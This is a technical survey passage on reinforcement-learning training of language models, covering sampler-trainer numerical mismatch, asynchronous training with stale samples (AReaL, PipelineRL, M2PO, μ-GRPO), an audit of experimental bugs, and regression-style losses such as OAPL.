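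FP16 is as fast as bfloat16 but has a narrower range. Small gradients can round to zero, so trainers multiply the loss by a large factor and divide the gradients by it afterwards. Very large models may also produce values above FP16's maximum. Raising only the inference engine's precision is a poor alternative, because 32-bit sampling made bfloat16 training stable but took nearly three times as long. A more precise trainer doesn't guarantee success either. In *Defeating the trainer-generator*, a 2026 report on the training library TRL, training failed to converge at the default 32-bit precision on a toy task whose only reward was for short answers.

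### Making the two programs match exactly

Higher numerical precision reduces the mismatch, and identical arithmetic in the sampler and trainer removes it. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines released batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Willison (2025), the company attributes differing outputs for the same prompt mainly to changing batch sizes, and its kernels made Qwen3-8B deterministic under vLLM. In the company's training experiments, runs without correction became unstable, importance weights helped, and exactly matching probabilities gave stable training with a KL divergence of zero between sampler and trainer.

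A deterministic inference engine can still compute different probabilities from the trainer if the two use different kernels. In November 2025, vLLM's developers matched every operation between vLLM and the training program TorchTitan for Qwen3 1.7B. In their demonstration, training reached a higher reward with matching kernels than without. But the matched run was 2.4 times slower, according to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*.

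The number of GPUs still affected the results, because splitting a sum among four GPUs orders the additions differently than splitting it among eight. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* fixes the order both within and across GPUs. With this change, Zhang, Ding and colleagues measured zero divergence between vLLM and FSDP, and higher rewards than with batch-invariant kernels alone.

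The slowdown has probably shrunk since then. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports cutting generation from 262 seconds to 5.4 and training from 157 seconds to 17.1. It lists exact matching among the features it added, but the timings may have been measured without it. In August 2026, vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) extended exact matching to Megatron. Unlike using FP16, exact matching still requires separate work for each new model design or kernel.

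### Which remedies hold up

VeXact provides a baseline without mismatch for testing corrections. With GRPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with VeXact kept the reward at about 0.93. In ordinary vLLM runs, the reward fell to about 0.4 when GRPO's ratio used the engine's probabilities, and eventually to almost zero when the trainer recomputed them. The best correction, which combined TIS with dropping chains whose total mismatch was too large, came close to VeXact's reward. Dropping chains alone did less well, apparently because a few extreme tokens can distort an update even when the chain as a whole looks normal.

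So a correction can work nearly as well as exact matching, at least for a small model on mathematics. But *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that developers without a matched run for comparison have to choose the limits largely by trial and error. This may be why TIS alone succeeded in Feng Yao and colleagues' experiments but failed in Qi and colleagues', which used different tasks, models and caps.

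Developers of open-weight models mostly report correcting for the mismatch in the loss. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) calls it critical to mask tokens whose ratio is too high or too low, because runs that ignore the mismatch can crash several days in. It also discards a whole chain if any token's ratio falls below 0.00001. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses IcePop, and *P1-VL* (2026), which trains a model for physics problems, masks whole chains based on the geometric mean of their tokens' ratios. DeepSeek has since worked on the arithmetic too, and its V4 model, released in 2026, uses batch-invariant kernels with optimizations to reduce their overhead. Labs that keep their weights private publish few such details, so it is hard to tell which remedies they use.

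Exact matching also can't correct for samples drawn from older weights. Many large systems now sample and train at the same time, which *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) warns can widen the numerical gap. These systems still need a correction for staleness, unless they accept the mismatch and change the objective, as Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*.

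## Sampling and training at the same time: AReaL and the limits of delay

In asynchronous training, a system samples and trains at the same time, on separate GPUs. This uses the hardware much more efficiently, but most chains are somewhat stale by the time the trainer uses them.

### Why the hardware waits

In synchronous training, the system samples a batch, waits for the longest chain to finish, trains on the batch and starts again. In an example from the slides for *AReaL*, an asynchronous training system, most chains in a batch take ten minutes but one takes two hours, which leaves most of the GPUs idle for 110 minutes. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), one batch of 32,000-token chains from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, while the GPUs used for training sit idle.

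Adding GPUs speeds up sampling less than one might expect, because spreading a batch over more GPUs gives each one fewer chains. A GPU generates the next token of many chains at once. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, a GPU's output rises almost in proportion to the number of chains, up to about 128. A GPU with five chains left therefore wastes most of its capacity.

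Sampling a bigger batch and making several updates on it spreads the waiting over more updates, but makes the later ones more off-policy. Piché and colleagues split learning speed into two factors, the reward gained per chain and the number of chains processed per hour. Staleness lowers the first factor, and busier hardware raises the second. A system that learns 20% less from each chain but processes twice as many per hour still learns 1.6 times as fast.

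Some earlier systems trained on one batch while sampling the next, so their chains were only a step or two old. They still had to wait for the longest chain in every batch.

### How AReaL works

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, removed this wait by no longer sampling in batches:

1. Sampling workers write chains continuously and start a new one whenever one finishes.
2. A separate service scores each finished chain and puts it in a buffer.
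3. The trainer takes chains from the buffer, oldest first, as soon as there are enough for a batch. It uses each chain once.
4. After each training step, the workers load the new weights.

Without a limit, the workers could get far ahead of the trainer and fill the buffer with old chains. AReaL therefore caps how far ahead they can get. If $N$ is the number of chains requested so far, $B$ the number in a training batch, $i$ the number of training steps completed and $D$ the cap, the controller sends out a new request only if

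$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + D.$$

The left-hand side is the number of full batches ahead of the new chain. Suppose a batch has 512 chains, the cap is 4 and the trainer has completed 10 steps. The controller can request chains up to number 7,680, which has 14 full batches ahead of it. If the trainer uses chains in the order they were requested, it reaches this one after 14 steps, when the chain is four steps old. The controller can't request chain 7,681 until the trainer completes another step. A cap of 0 gives ordinary synchronous training.

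### One chain, several models

AReaL's workers stop partway through their current chains to load new weights, then continue from the same token, rather than finishing the chains first. In tests on four machines, this raised sampling speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

As a result, version 10 might write the first 3,000 tokens of a chain and version 11 the rest. PPO assumes that a single old policy wrote the whole chain. Fu and colleagues prove that some single policy would produce the same chain with the same probabilities. Here, that policy uses version 10's probabilities for the first 3,000 tokens and version 11's after that. The trainer can compute the token-level importance ratio as usual, because all it needs from the old policy is the probability each token had when the worker sampled it.

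### Separating the sampler from the clipping reference

Ordinary clipping works badly with old chains. Suppose the sampler gave a token in a correct chain a probability of 10%, and other updates have since raised it to 14%. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.4, above the usual limit of 1.2, so the token contributes nothing even to the first update on its chain.

Fu and colleagues use a decoupled objective, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman had proposed in 2022. It measures the clipping range from a recent policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, instead of from the sampler $\mu$. For a token with advantage $A$, the term is

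$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(uA,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad u = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

The first factor corrects for the age of the sample, and clipping limits only how far the learner moves from the recent policy. In the example, the first factor is 1.4 and $u$ starts at 1, so the token keeps its gradient until its probability passes 16.8%. The original method used a moving average of past model weights as the recent policy. Fu and colleagues found that this required too many computing resources for large models, so they use the model weights from just before each training step. TIS would cap the first factor, but AReaL's formula does not.

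### How much delay AReaL tolerated

Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different caps, with and without the decoupled objective. The model started at 29.3% on AIME 2024. These are its scores after 250 training steps:

| Cap (training steps) | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, decoupled | MATH-500, ordinary | MATH-500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
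| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| none | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

With the decoupled objective, delays of up to eight steps reduced accuracy only slightly. The ordinary objective did much worse from four steps on, and its scores were strangely lower at 4 than at 8 and 16. Fu and colleagues ran each setting only once, all with the same random seed, so the very low scores at 4 may be due to chance. The cap on delay counts training steps, each with several weight updates, so a cap of 8 allows a staleness well above 8 in the sense used here.

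With a cap of 8, AReaL trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 hours for its synchronous version, and reached nearly the same final accuracy. The headline speedup of 2.77 times comes from this comparison. The synchronous version was slower than verl, a widely used training library, which would have taken an estimated 33.6 hours. Across four model sizes, AReaL was 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as verl, with the smallest gain on the largest model (32 billion parameters).

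### Changing the weights after every update

PipelineRL also changes the sampler's weights in the middle of a chain, but it does so after every update. Staleness therefore varies within a chain, whereas in conventional training all the tokens in a chain are equally stale. If the longest chain takes 16 minutes to write and an update takes 2 minutes, then when that chain is finished, its first token is about eight updates old and its last tokens are almost fresh.

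AReaL and PipelineRL also treat the KV cache differently. This cache stores intermediate results for the tokens so far, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole prefix for each new token. When the weights change, AReaL discards the cache and recomputes it with the new weights. PipelineRL keeps the cache, which saves time but means that the updated model continues from intermediate results computed with the old weights.

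To test whether this matters, Piché and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every update of a training run. They then generated chains of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next checkpoint at regular intervals, with a maximum lag of 32 updates. The mixed chains stayed close to what the newest checkpoint would have generated, as measured by KL divergence. Chains generated entirely by an old checkpoint were further away, and the distance grew with the checkpoint's age. Keeping the old cache made the mixed chains only slightly worse.

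Piché and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 128 GPUs, using REINFORCE with importance weights capped at 5. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional training with 32 updates per batch. Conventional training diverged with 64 updates, so 32 was the most it could use. The speedup is partly an estimate, because they simulated the conventional method inside PipelineRL and calculated how fast an efficient version would have run.

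Some of PipelineRL's tokens were more than 50,000 chains old, or about 49 updates. To measure how much this mattered overall, Piché and colleagues used the effective sample size, which for $n$ samples with importance weights $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The normalized effective sample size is 1 for fresh samples and falls as the importance weights become more uneven. PipelineRL's value was similar to that of conventional training with eight updates per batch, so the age of the oldest token in a batch is a poor measure of how off-policy the batch is.

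By 2026, asynchronous training was common in open-source software. Hugging Face surveyed 16 libraries that put sampling and training on separate GPUs, connect them with a buffer and transfer weights without making either side wait. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* explains how to pause chains in progress while new weights load. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* describes an option to switch weights mid-chain in the same way and warns that it adds off-policy noise.

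Developers of large models use these methods too. Piché and colleagues note that Mistral independently introduced mid-chain updates for its 2025 reasoning model Magistral. *DORA* (2026) describes another asynchronous system, developed with support from the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan. *SPO++* (2026) presents a method for training agents asynchronously. But library features aren't enough to tell how much delay developers allow when they train their largest models.

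### Delay and learning rate

Limiting staleness alone can't guarantee stability, because ten small updates may change a model less than one large one. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore varied delay and learning rate together. The experiments used GRPO with no correction for staleness beyond its usual clipping. The sampler received new weights once every $S$ updates, so staleness rose from 0 to $S-1$ and dropped back to 0 with each new set of weights.

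They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed:

| Interval $S$ | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

In the table, the product of interval and learning rate is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for every stable run and at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ for every collapsed run. Among the collapsed runs, the time to collapse was about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ divided by the learning rate, regardless of the interval.

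For example, an interval of 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ give a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and training is unstable. It is predicted to collapse after 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / (2 × 10⁻⁷) = 160 updates, when the sampler has received new weights ten times. Halving either the interval or the learning rate reduces the product to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and training is stable.

Lowering the learning rate can also just delay collapse. With an interval of 32, going from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ doubles the time to collapse. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, however, the 3-billion-parameter model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing, although the formula predicts collapse at 400. The product of interval and learning rate in that run is 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, so the boundary for this model lies between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

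The product probably matters because the optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients so that the size of each update depends mostly on the learning rate. After $S$ updates, the learner's distance from the sampler is therefore at most roughly proportional to $S$ times the learning rate. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient error is at most proportional to this distance.

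An upper limit on the error doesn't explain why training collapses, so Song and colleagues use a simplified model in which stale gradients push the weights further in the direction they were already moving. Above a threshold, the weights drift at a steady speed until they leave the region where the training objective is reliable. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the learning rate and doesn't depend on the interval. They didn't measure this drift directly, so the explanation remains a hypothesis that fits the collapse times.

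The fit is also less exact than it looks. They dated each collapse by the first version of the sampler that showed it, so the timing is only accurate to within one interval. For example, the entry of 32 updates for an interval of 32 means the model collapsed sometime in the first 32 updates. They calculate that the results are compatible with any constant between 2.88 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most settings had only one run, though three seeds for the larger model at an interval of 32 gave identical collapse times.

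The constants also vary between setups. Qwen3-8B, trained on different problems with an interval of 16, took twice as long to collapse at each learning rate. The sweep had no run with an interval of 1, which would have shown whether the higher learning rates were safe even with fresh samples.

The effect of clipping in these runs is also unclear. In the paper's formula, the importance ratio compares the learner with the sampler. But the paper doesn't specify whether verl, the software used for the runs, took the old probabilities from the sampler's records or recomputed them with the trainer. The runs made one update per batch, so if verl recomputed them, every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

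### Delays of hundreds of updates

Much longer delays are possible with a different rule for dropping tokens. In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) first trained models on chains from the starting model, then only on chains at least 256 updates old. GRPO with its usual clipping learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy than with fresher chains. Without clipping, it at first learned much better than with clipping, sometimes as well as with fresher chains, but then collapsed.

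So the old chains still contained useful information, and clipping removed some of it. Haizhong Zheng and colleagues examined 90 million training tokens and found that those with ratios furthest from 1 were mostly ones where the model was uncertain what to write next. Frequently clipped tokens included "First", "Thus" and "simplify", which often begin a new step in the reasoning.

Their method, M2PO, limits the average change over a batch instead of the change in each token. For $n$ tokens with importance ratios $r_i$, it computes

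$$M_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\log r_i)^2.$$

If the average squared log-ratio exceeds 0.04, M2PO drops the tokens with the largest values one at a time until the average is low enough. Squaring prevents increases and decreases from cancelling out, as they could in a simple average of log-ratios. As in PPO, the rule applies only to tokens whose probabilities have already moved in the intended direction.

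Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens from correct chains. Of these, 990 have a log-ratio of 0.05 and ten have a log-ratio of 2, making those ten 7.4 times as likely as when they were sampled. The average squared log-ratio is 0.042. Dropping one of the ten lowers it to 0.039, which is within M2PO's limit, so M2PO keeps the other nine. Ordinary clipping would drop all ten.

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The "fresh" runs made four updates per batch, so their chains were up to three updates old.

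| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

M2PO with old chains beat GRPO with fresh ones on five of the six models, but the algorithms differ, so this doesn't show that old chains are better. When Haizhong Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model using M2PO with both fresh and old chains, the final accuracy was nearly the same. All the scores come from the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, so they are somewhat inflated. Most of the other methods tested at this delay, including TOPR and AReaL's objective, became unstable early in training.

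These results are hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' collapses. Both groups trained Llama 3.2 3B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Clipped GRPO kept learning here from chains at least 256 updates old, but in Song and colleagues' runs it collapsed within 32 updates on chains at most 7 updates old. A sudden collapse after early progress looks more like the runs without clipping, so Song and colleagues' clipping may have been inactive. But the training problems and several other settings also differed.

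Tian and colleagues went further with μ-GRPO, which makes 1,024 updates on each set of chains. To avoid training on abandoned prefixes, it normally drops an entire below-average chain if any token's ratio falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. INTELLECT-3's training uses a similar rule against numerical mismatch. For all other tokens, μ-GRPO's clipping range is 0 to 5. The ratios use probabilities stored by the sampler, so the clipping does take effect here.

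These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for three of the five models, with total training time in hours:

| Method | Updates per sampling stage | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 47.3 (23.7 h) | 50.3 (58.2 h) | 66.1 (61.9 h) |
| GRPO | 1,024 | 41.8 (17.9 h) | 41.2 (23.6 h) | 60.2 (54.5 h) |
| M2PO | 1,024 | 46.8 (20.2 h) | 50.1 (49.7 h) | 67.8 (68.3 h) |
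| μ-GRPO | 1,024 | 48.0 (18.1 h) | 48.2 (25.9 h) | 68.6 (51.3 h) |

μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models but lost two points on Qwen3 8B. It was 1.5 times as fast on average. On a programming task, it came within a point of GRPO (38.6% versus 39.3%) in less than half the time.

μ-GRPO normally alternates between sampling and training, so the hardware gains come from switching only four times in a run. Tian and colleagues also tested it asynchronously, with sampling and training on separate GPUs and a maximum delay of 1,024 updates. Accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 47.9% for asynchronous GRPO with a maximum delay of 4. The trainer spent 0.6% of its time waiting for chains instead of 24.2%, and the total time fell from 22.3 hours to 17.4.

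New samples still helped. With 4,096 updates in total, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 45.7% when it sampled once (at the start), 46.1% when it sampled twice and 48.0% when it sampled four times. Sampling eight times brought no further gain in this test, at 47.3%.

### Four errors that changed a comparison

Comparisons under long delays are easy to get wrong. In *Probe the Harness*, Taiheng Pan describes how errors in his own experiments made a new method, SAN, look better than it was. SAN reduces the weight of tokens to which the learner assigns unusually low probability for their chain, and it doesn't need the sampler's probabilities. Pan compared it with PPO-style clipping and TIS on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. SAN performed better than both in verl and in a smaller single-GPU training program he had written. He then checked the code and logs line by line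 and found four problems.

The most serious problem was that the clipping did nothing. The software recomputed the old probabilities with the trainer, so with one update per batch every ratio was exactly 1. SAN's large lead had therefore been over a method with no correction for staleness. When the sampler received new weights only every 96 updates, GRPO peaked at 73–74% and then fell to between 10% and 28% in three runs. TIS, which used the sampler's recorded probabilities, ended at 76–79%, and a variant of SAN ended at 75–77%.

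In the logs, the share of clipped tokens was zero at every update, even though the KL divergence between sampler and learner rose to 7–9 nats per token. If clipping had been working, it would have affected many tokens at a gap that large.

The launch script also mistakenly overwrote the random seed for the order of the training data whenever TIS was switched on. The three TIS runs therefore saw the problems in the same order, while the other methods' runs used three different orders. Before Pan restored the seeds, all nine runs with SAN or its variants beat all six runs with the other methods at an interval of 64 updates. Afterward, their average lead over TIS was only 0.9 points, and TIS was ahead on one of the three data orders.

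In the single-GPU program, the problem was the buffer of old chains. It was supposed to supply chains 32 updates old, but until it filled, it supplied the oldest batch available. That was always the first one, so the model trained on the same 48 chains for 33 updates, while the logged age of the data looked correct. TIS's reward fell to zero in these runs. With a new batch for every update, TIS learned steadily and solved 67–68% of test problems. SAN still did better in this program, solving 75–77%.

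The last error was a mismatch between the code and the written description. Two variants of SAN were supposed to differ from the original only in the model they used to judge which tokens were surprising, but the code also scaled their losses differently. The scores were still valid, but one couldn't tell from them which of the two changes had caused a difference. Pan recommends computing each loss and its gradient on a fixed example and comparing the results with the formula.

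These errors don't show that published comparisons are wrong, and the studies of stale data that Pan checked did compare the learner with the sampler. But verl's documentation describes recomputing the old probabilities as common, so a baseline labelled "PPO" or "GRPO" may have no working correction for delay. A paper can rule this out by reporting the share of clipped tokens alongside the divergence between sampler and learner. Comparing the order of problems in each run's first batches would reveal the seed error, and counting distinct batches would reveal the faulty buffer.

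Pan's runs show how GRPO behaves when clipping is definitely inactive, which helps in judging Song and colleagues' results. At an interval of 64 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the product of the two was 40 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed, yet Pan's uncorrected GRPO scored 74–78% after 100 updates. Inactive clipping therefore can't fully explain why the Llama runs failed so early. Pan used a different model, chains of at most 512 tokens instead of 4,096, and 128 chains per update instead of 2,048. Developers would need to measure the safe combination of delay and learning rate again for each setup, as Song and colleagues recommend.

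## Training on old samples without importance ratios: OAPL

The asynchronous systems above weight, clip or drop old chains to keep the update close to an on-policy one. Ritter and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary. Their algorithm, OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), replaces the policy gradient with a regression problem whose ideal solution is the same whichever model generated the chains.

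### From a penalty to a regression

OAPL starts from the objective behind the off-policy derivation of group-relative REINFORCE, reward minus a KL penalty, but measures the penalty from the sampler $\mu$ instead of the current learner:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

The number $\beta$, called the temperature, sets the price of moving away, and the best policy has the same form as before:

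$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\big]}.$$

(Fine-tuning on the sampler's chains with weights $e^{r/\beta}$ aims at the same distribution.) Write $V^*(x)$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of the denominator. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

$V^*$ is the best achievable value of the objective (reward minus penalty), so the right-hand side is an advantage measured against the best policy instead of the current one.

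OAPL trains the learner to satisfy this equation. The sampler writes $G$ chains for a prompt, and the trainer estimates the value from them and minimizes the squared error:

$$\hat V(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r_i/\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)} - \big(r_i - \hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2.$$

After every $L$ updates, the system copies the learner's weights to the sampler and deletes the stored chains, so all the chains in use come from one version of the model.

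The loss still needs the sampler's recorded probabilities, but it fits the logarithm of the ratio instead of using the ratio as a weight. This keeps the values manageable for whole chains, since even a ratio of 21,000 has a logarithm of only about 10. Because the recorded probabilities come from the inference engine, the loss accounts for numerical mismatch as well as delay.

### Eight chains, two correct

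Suppose the sampler writes eight chains, two of them correct, and the temperature is 1. The value estimate is

$$\hat V = \log \frac{2e + 6}{8} \approx 0.357.$$

The target for the log-ratio is 1 − 0.357 = 0.643 for a correct chain and −0.357 for a wrong one. The loss is therefore lowest when each correct chain is $e^{0.643} \approx 1.90$ times as likely as it was under the sampler, and each wrong chain is 0.70 times as likely.

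The gradient pushes up the log-probability of chain $i$ in proportion to

$$r_i - \hat V - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)}.$$

For a wrong chain, this push starts at −0.357, shrinks to zero as the chain's probability falls to 70% of its old value, and turns positive if the probability falls further. Neither REINFORCE without ratios nor clipping reverses a push in this way.

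If the sampler's true success rate on this problem is 25%, a learner that reached the targets would solve it 47.5% of the time. After the next synchronization, the penalty applies to distance from the new sampler, so the gains accumulate. Each round in which the learner reaches the targets multiplies the odds of success by $e$, so the success rate would be 71% after the second round and 87% after the third.

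### Why the source of the chains shouldn't matter

OAPL's equation holds for each chain separately, whereas the policy gradient is an average over the learner's own chains. If a learner satisfies the equation on every chain, its total error is zero no matter how often each chain appears in the data.

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove the converse for a closely related loss in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. Only the best policy reaches the minimum, as long as the sampler gives some probability to every chain the reference model could write. In OAPL the sampler still affects the result in one way, because it is also the model from which the penalty measures distance.

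The argument assumes an exact value $V^*$, unlimited chains and a network that can satisfy all the equations at once. In practice, training uses a few chains per problem, and the network satisfies their equations only approximately. Chains that appear more often then affect the fit more, so training on old chains can produce a different model than training on fresh ones.

### Two temperatures

Ritter and colleagues also depart from the derivation in their experiments, using a temperature of 1 to estimate the value and 0.001 in the loss. They took this practice from A\*-PO, the algorithm OAPL is based on. Brantley, Chen and colleagues introduced A\*-PO for on-policy training in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025).

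With these settings, the target log-ratios in the example become 643 and −357. Over a chain of 10,000 tokens, they amount to making each token only about 6.6% more likely or 3.5% less likely. Tang and colleagues point out that the gradient of the squared penalty grows with the length of the chain, so the temperature should shrink in proportion.

But no model can meet all the new targets at once. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, training can't make its correct chains more than four times as likely on average, because their total probability would exceed 1. Some error therefore always remains, and the argument that the source of the chains doesn't matter no longer strictly applies.

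### Results on competition mathematics

Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with chains of up to 16,384 tokens. OAPL's sampler received new weights every 50 updates. The GRPO sampler was at most one step behind, and importance weights corrected for differences between the inference engine and the trainer. GRPO was therefore a reasonable baseline with nearly fresh samples.

OAPL scored higher than GRPO on all three sets of competition problems, with one, five or ten attempts per problem, and its accuracy varied less during training. Each result averages the best accuracy from each of three runs, which overstates the accuracy of both methods. Ritter and colleagues chose OAPL's temperatures from four combinations and describe no similar search for GRPO. OAPL also learned steadily with an interval of 100 updates, but they plotted no GRPO run for comparison.

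The entropy of the model's outputs, which measures how varied they are, collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. This may explain why OAPL generally kept its lead in pass@k as the number of attempts rose to 256. The exception was the BRUMO competition, where both methods solved over 90% of the problems within 64 attempts. Both methods also beat the untrained model at every number of attempts, unlike in the studies where reinforcement learning helped only with few attempts.

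Ritter and colleagues credit the varied outputs to the penalty and to the infrequent synchronization. The experiment can't separate their effects because OAPL and GRPO differed in both. Isolating the effect of infrequent synchronization would require OAPL runs with fresh samples.

### Results on code, and a score nobody could reproduce

The longest delay was in an experiment on programming. The comparison was with DeepCoder, an openly released model that other researchers had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B using a modified GRPO. Ritter and colleagues started from the same model and trained it in two rounds:

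1. The starting model wrote eight solutions to every problem in DeepCoder's training set. They removed problems with no correct solution and trained on the rest once, making 418 updates without synchronizing.
2. The resulting model wrote new solutions to 4,000 of the problems, and they trained on these four times over.

On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every number of attempts. Its training used about 200,000 sampled solutions, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Part of DeepCoder's training used shorter outputs, and counting those as half a sample each lowers its total to about 580,000.

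DeepCoder's developers reported an accuracy of 60.6%. Ritter and colleagues measured a lower figure despite trying to match the sampling settings and software, and they mention that others had the same difficulty. Their claim that OAPL performs as well as DeepCoder is based on this lower figure. They also evaluated the OAPL model after each of the four passes in the second round and reported the best result, which gives OAPL a small advantage. Neither problem cancels the threefold reduction in samples, though that reduction comes from a single training run.

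In *KARL* (2026), Databricks used OAPL on a larger mixture-of-experts model, GLM 4.5 Air, to train an agent that searches document collections. The loss counts only the tokens the model wrote, not the search results. Three rounds of sampling and training raised the agent's score on writing biomedical reports from 66.0 to 85.0. Training was stable without clipping, deleting chains or recording which experts the sampler had used. Other developers have needed all three for such models. The report doesn't compare OAPL with GRPO. The model also wrote new training questions between rounds, so the improvement isn't due to the loss alone.

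### Was the delay 100 times longer?

Ritter and colleagues describe their training as 100 times more off-policy than prior approaches. That is about right if they are comparing it with GRPO at four updates per batch. But M2PO had already been used in 2025 to train on chains at least 256 updates old. OAPL's delay peaked at 418 updates at the end of the first round and averaged about 209 over that round, so M2PO's chains were older on average.

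M2PO and Tian and colleagues' μ-GRPO can also handle long delays, and both use importance ratios, so removing the ratios from the loss isn't necessary. OAPL's advantage is that it needs no rule for which tokens to drop, although it needs two well-chosen temperatures.

### Related losses, and whether fresh samples still help

Several earlier methods also fit log-ratios to rewards. They differ mainly in the model from which they measure the ratio and in what they subtract from the reward:

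| Method | Ratio measured from | Baseline | Chains used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\*-PO | the starting model | value estimated once, before training | fresh |
| AGRO | a fixed reference model | group average of reward minus penalty | fresh or old |
| Trajectory balance | a fixed reference model | same as AGRO | fresh or old |
| Kimi K2's loss | the latest sampler | group average of reward | from the latest sampler |
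| OAPL | the latest sampler | value estimated from each group | from the latest sampler |

A\*-PO uses this kind of loss with fresh chains. The starting model generates eight chains per problem to estimate the value, and then each update needs only one new chain per problem. Brantley and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way in 11 hours, and it solved 76.2% of MATH-500. GRPO took 20 hours and reached 73.2%. With smaller models, the accuracies were almost equal (57.8% and 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters). GRPO used only two chains per problem here, far fewer than usual, so the comparison probably understates GRPO's performance.

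Tang and colleagues' method is called Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO). For the best policy, reward minus penalty is the same for every chain, so AGRO minimizes the variance of that quantity within a group. This removes the need to estimate $V^*$. Its loss is the same as the pairwise loss from which Yao (not Feng Yao), Chen and colleagues derived group-relative REINFORCE, except that the reference model stays fixed.

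Tang and colleagues tested AGRO on Llama 3 8B, replacing about half of the fresh chains with old ones. The model improved more slowly per update than with only fresh chains, but it gained as much reward for a given distance from the reference model. In a run that used only the reference model's chains, AGRO outperformed a policy gradient with a KL penalty. However, they warn that learning can become unstable when the data are extremely off-policy.

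Trajectory balance comes from research on generative flow networks, models trained to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) derive AGRO's loss from trajectory balance, apart from a constant factor. In their system, several GPUs write chains into a replay buffer while another trains the model. On GSM8K, the system was about 1.5 times as fast as asynchronous DPO and 1.8 points more accurate.

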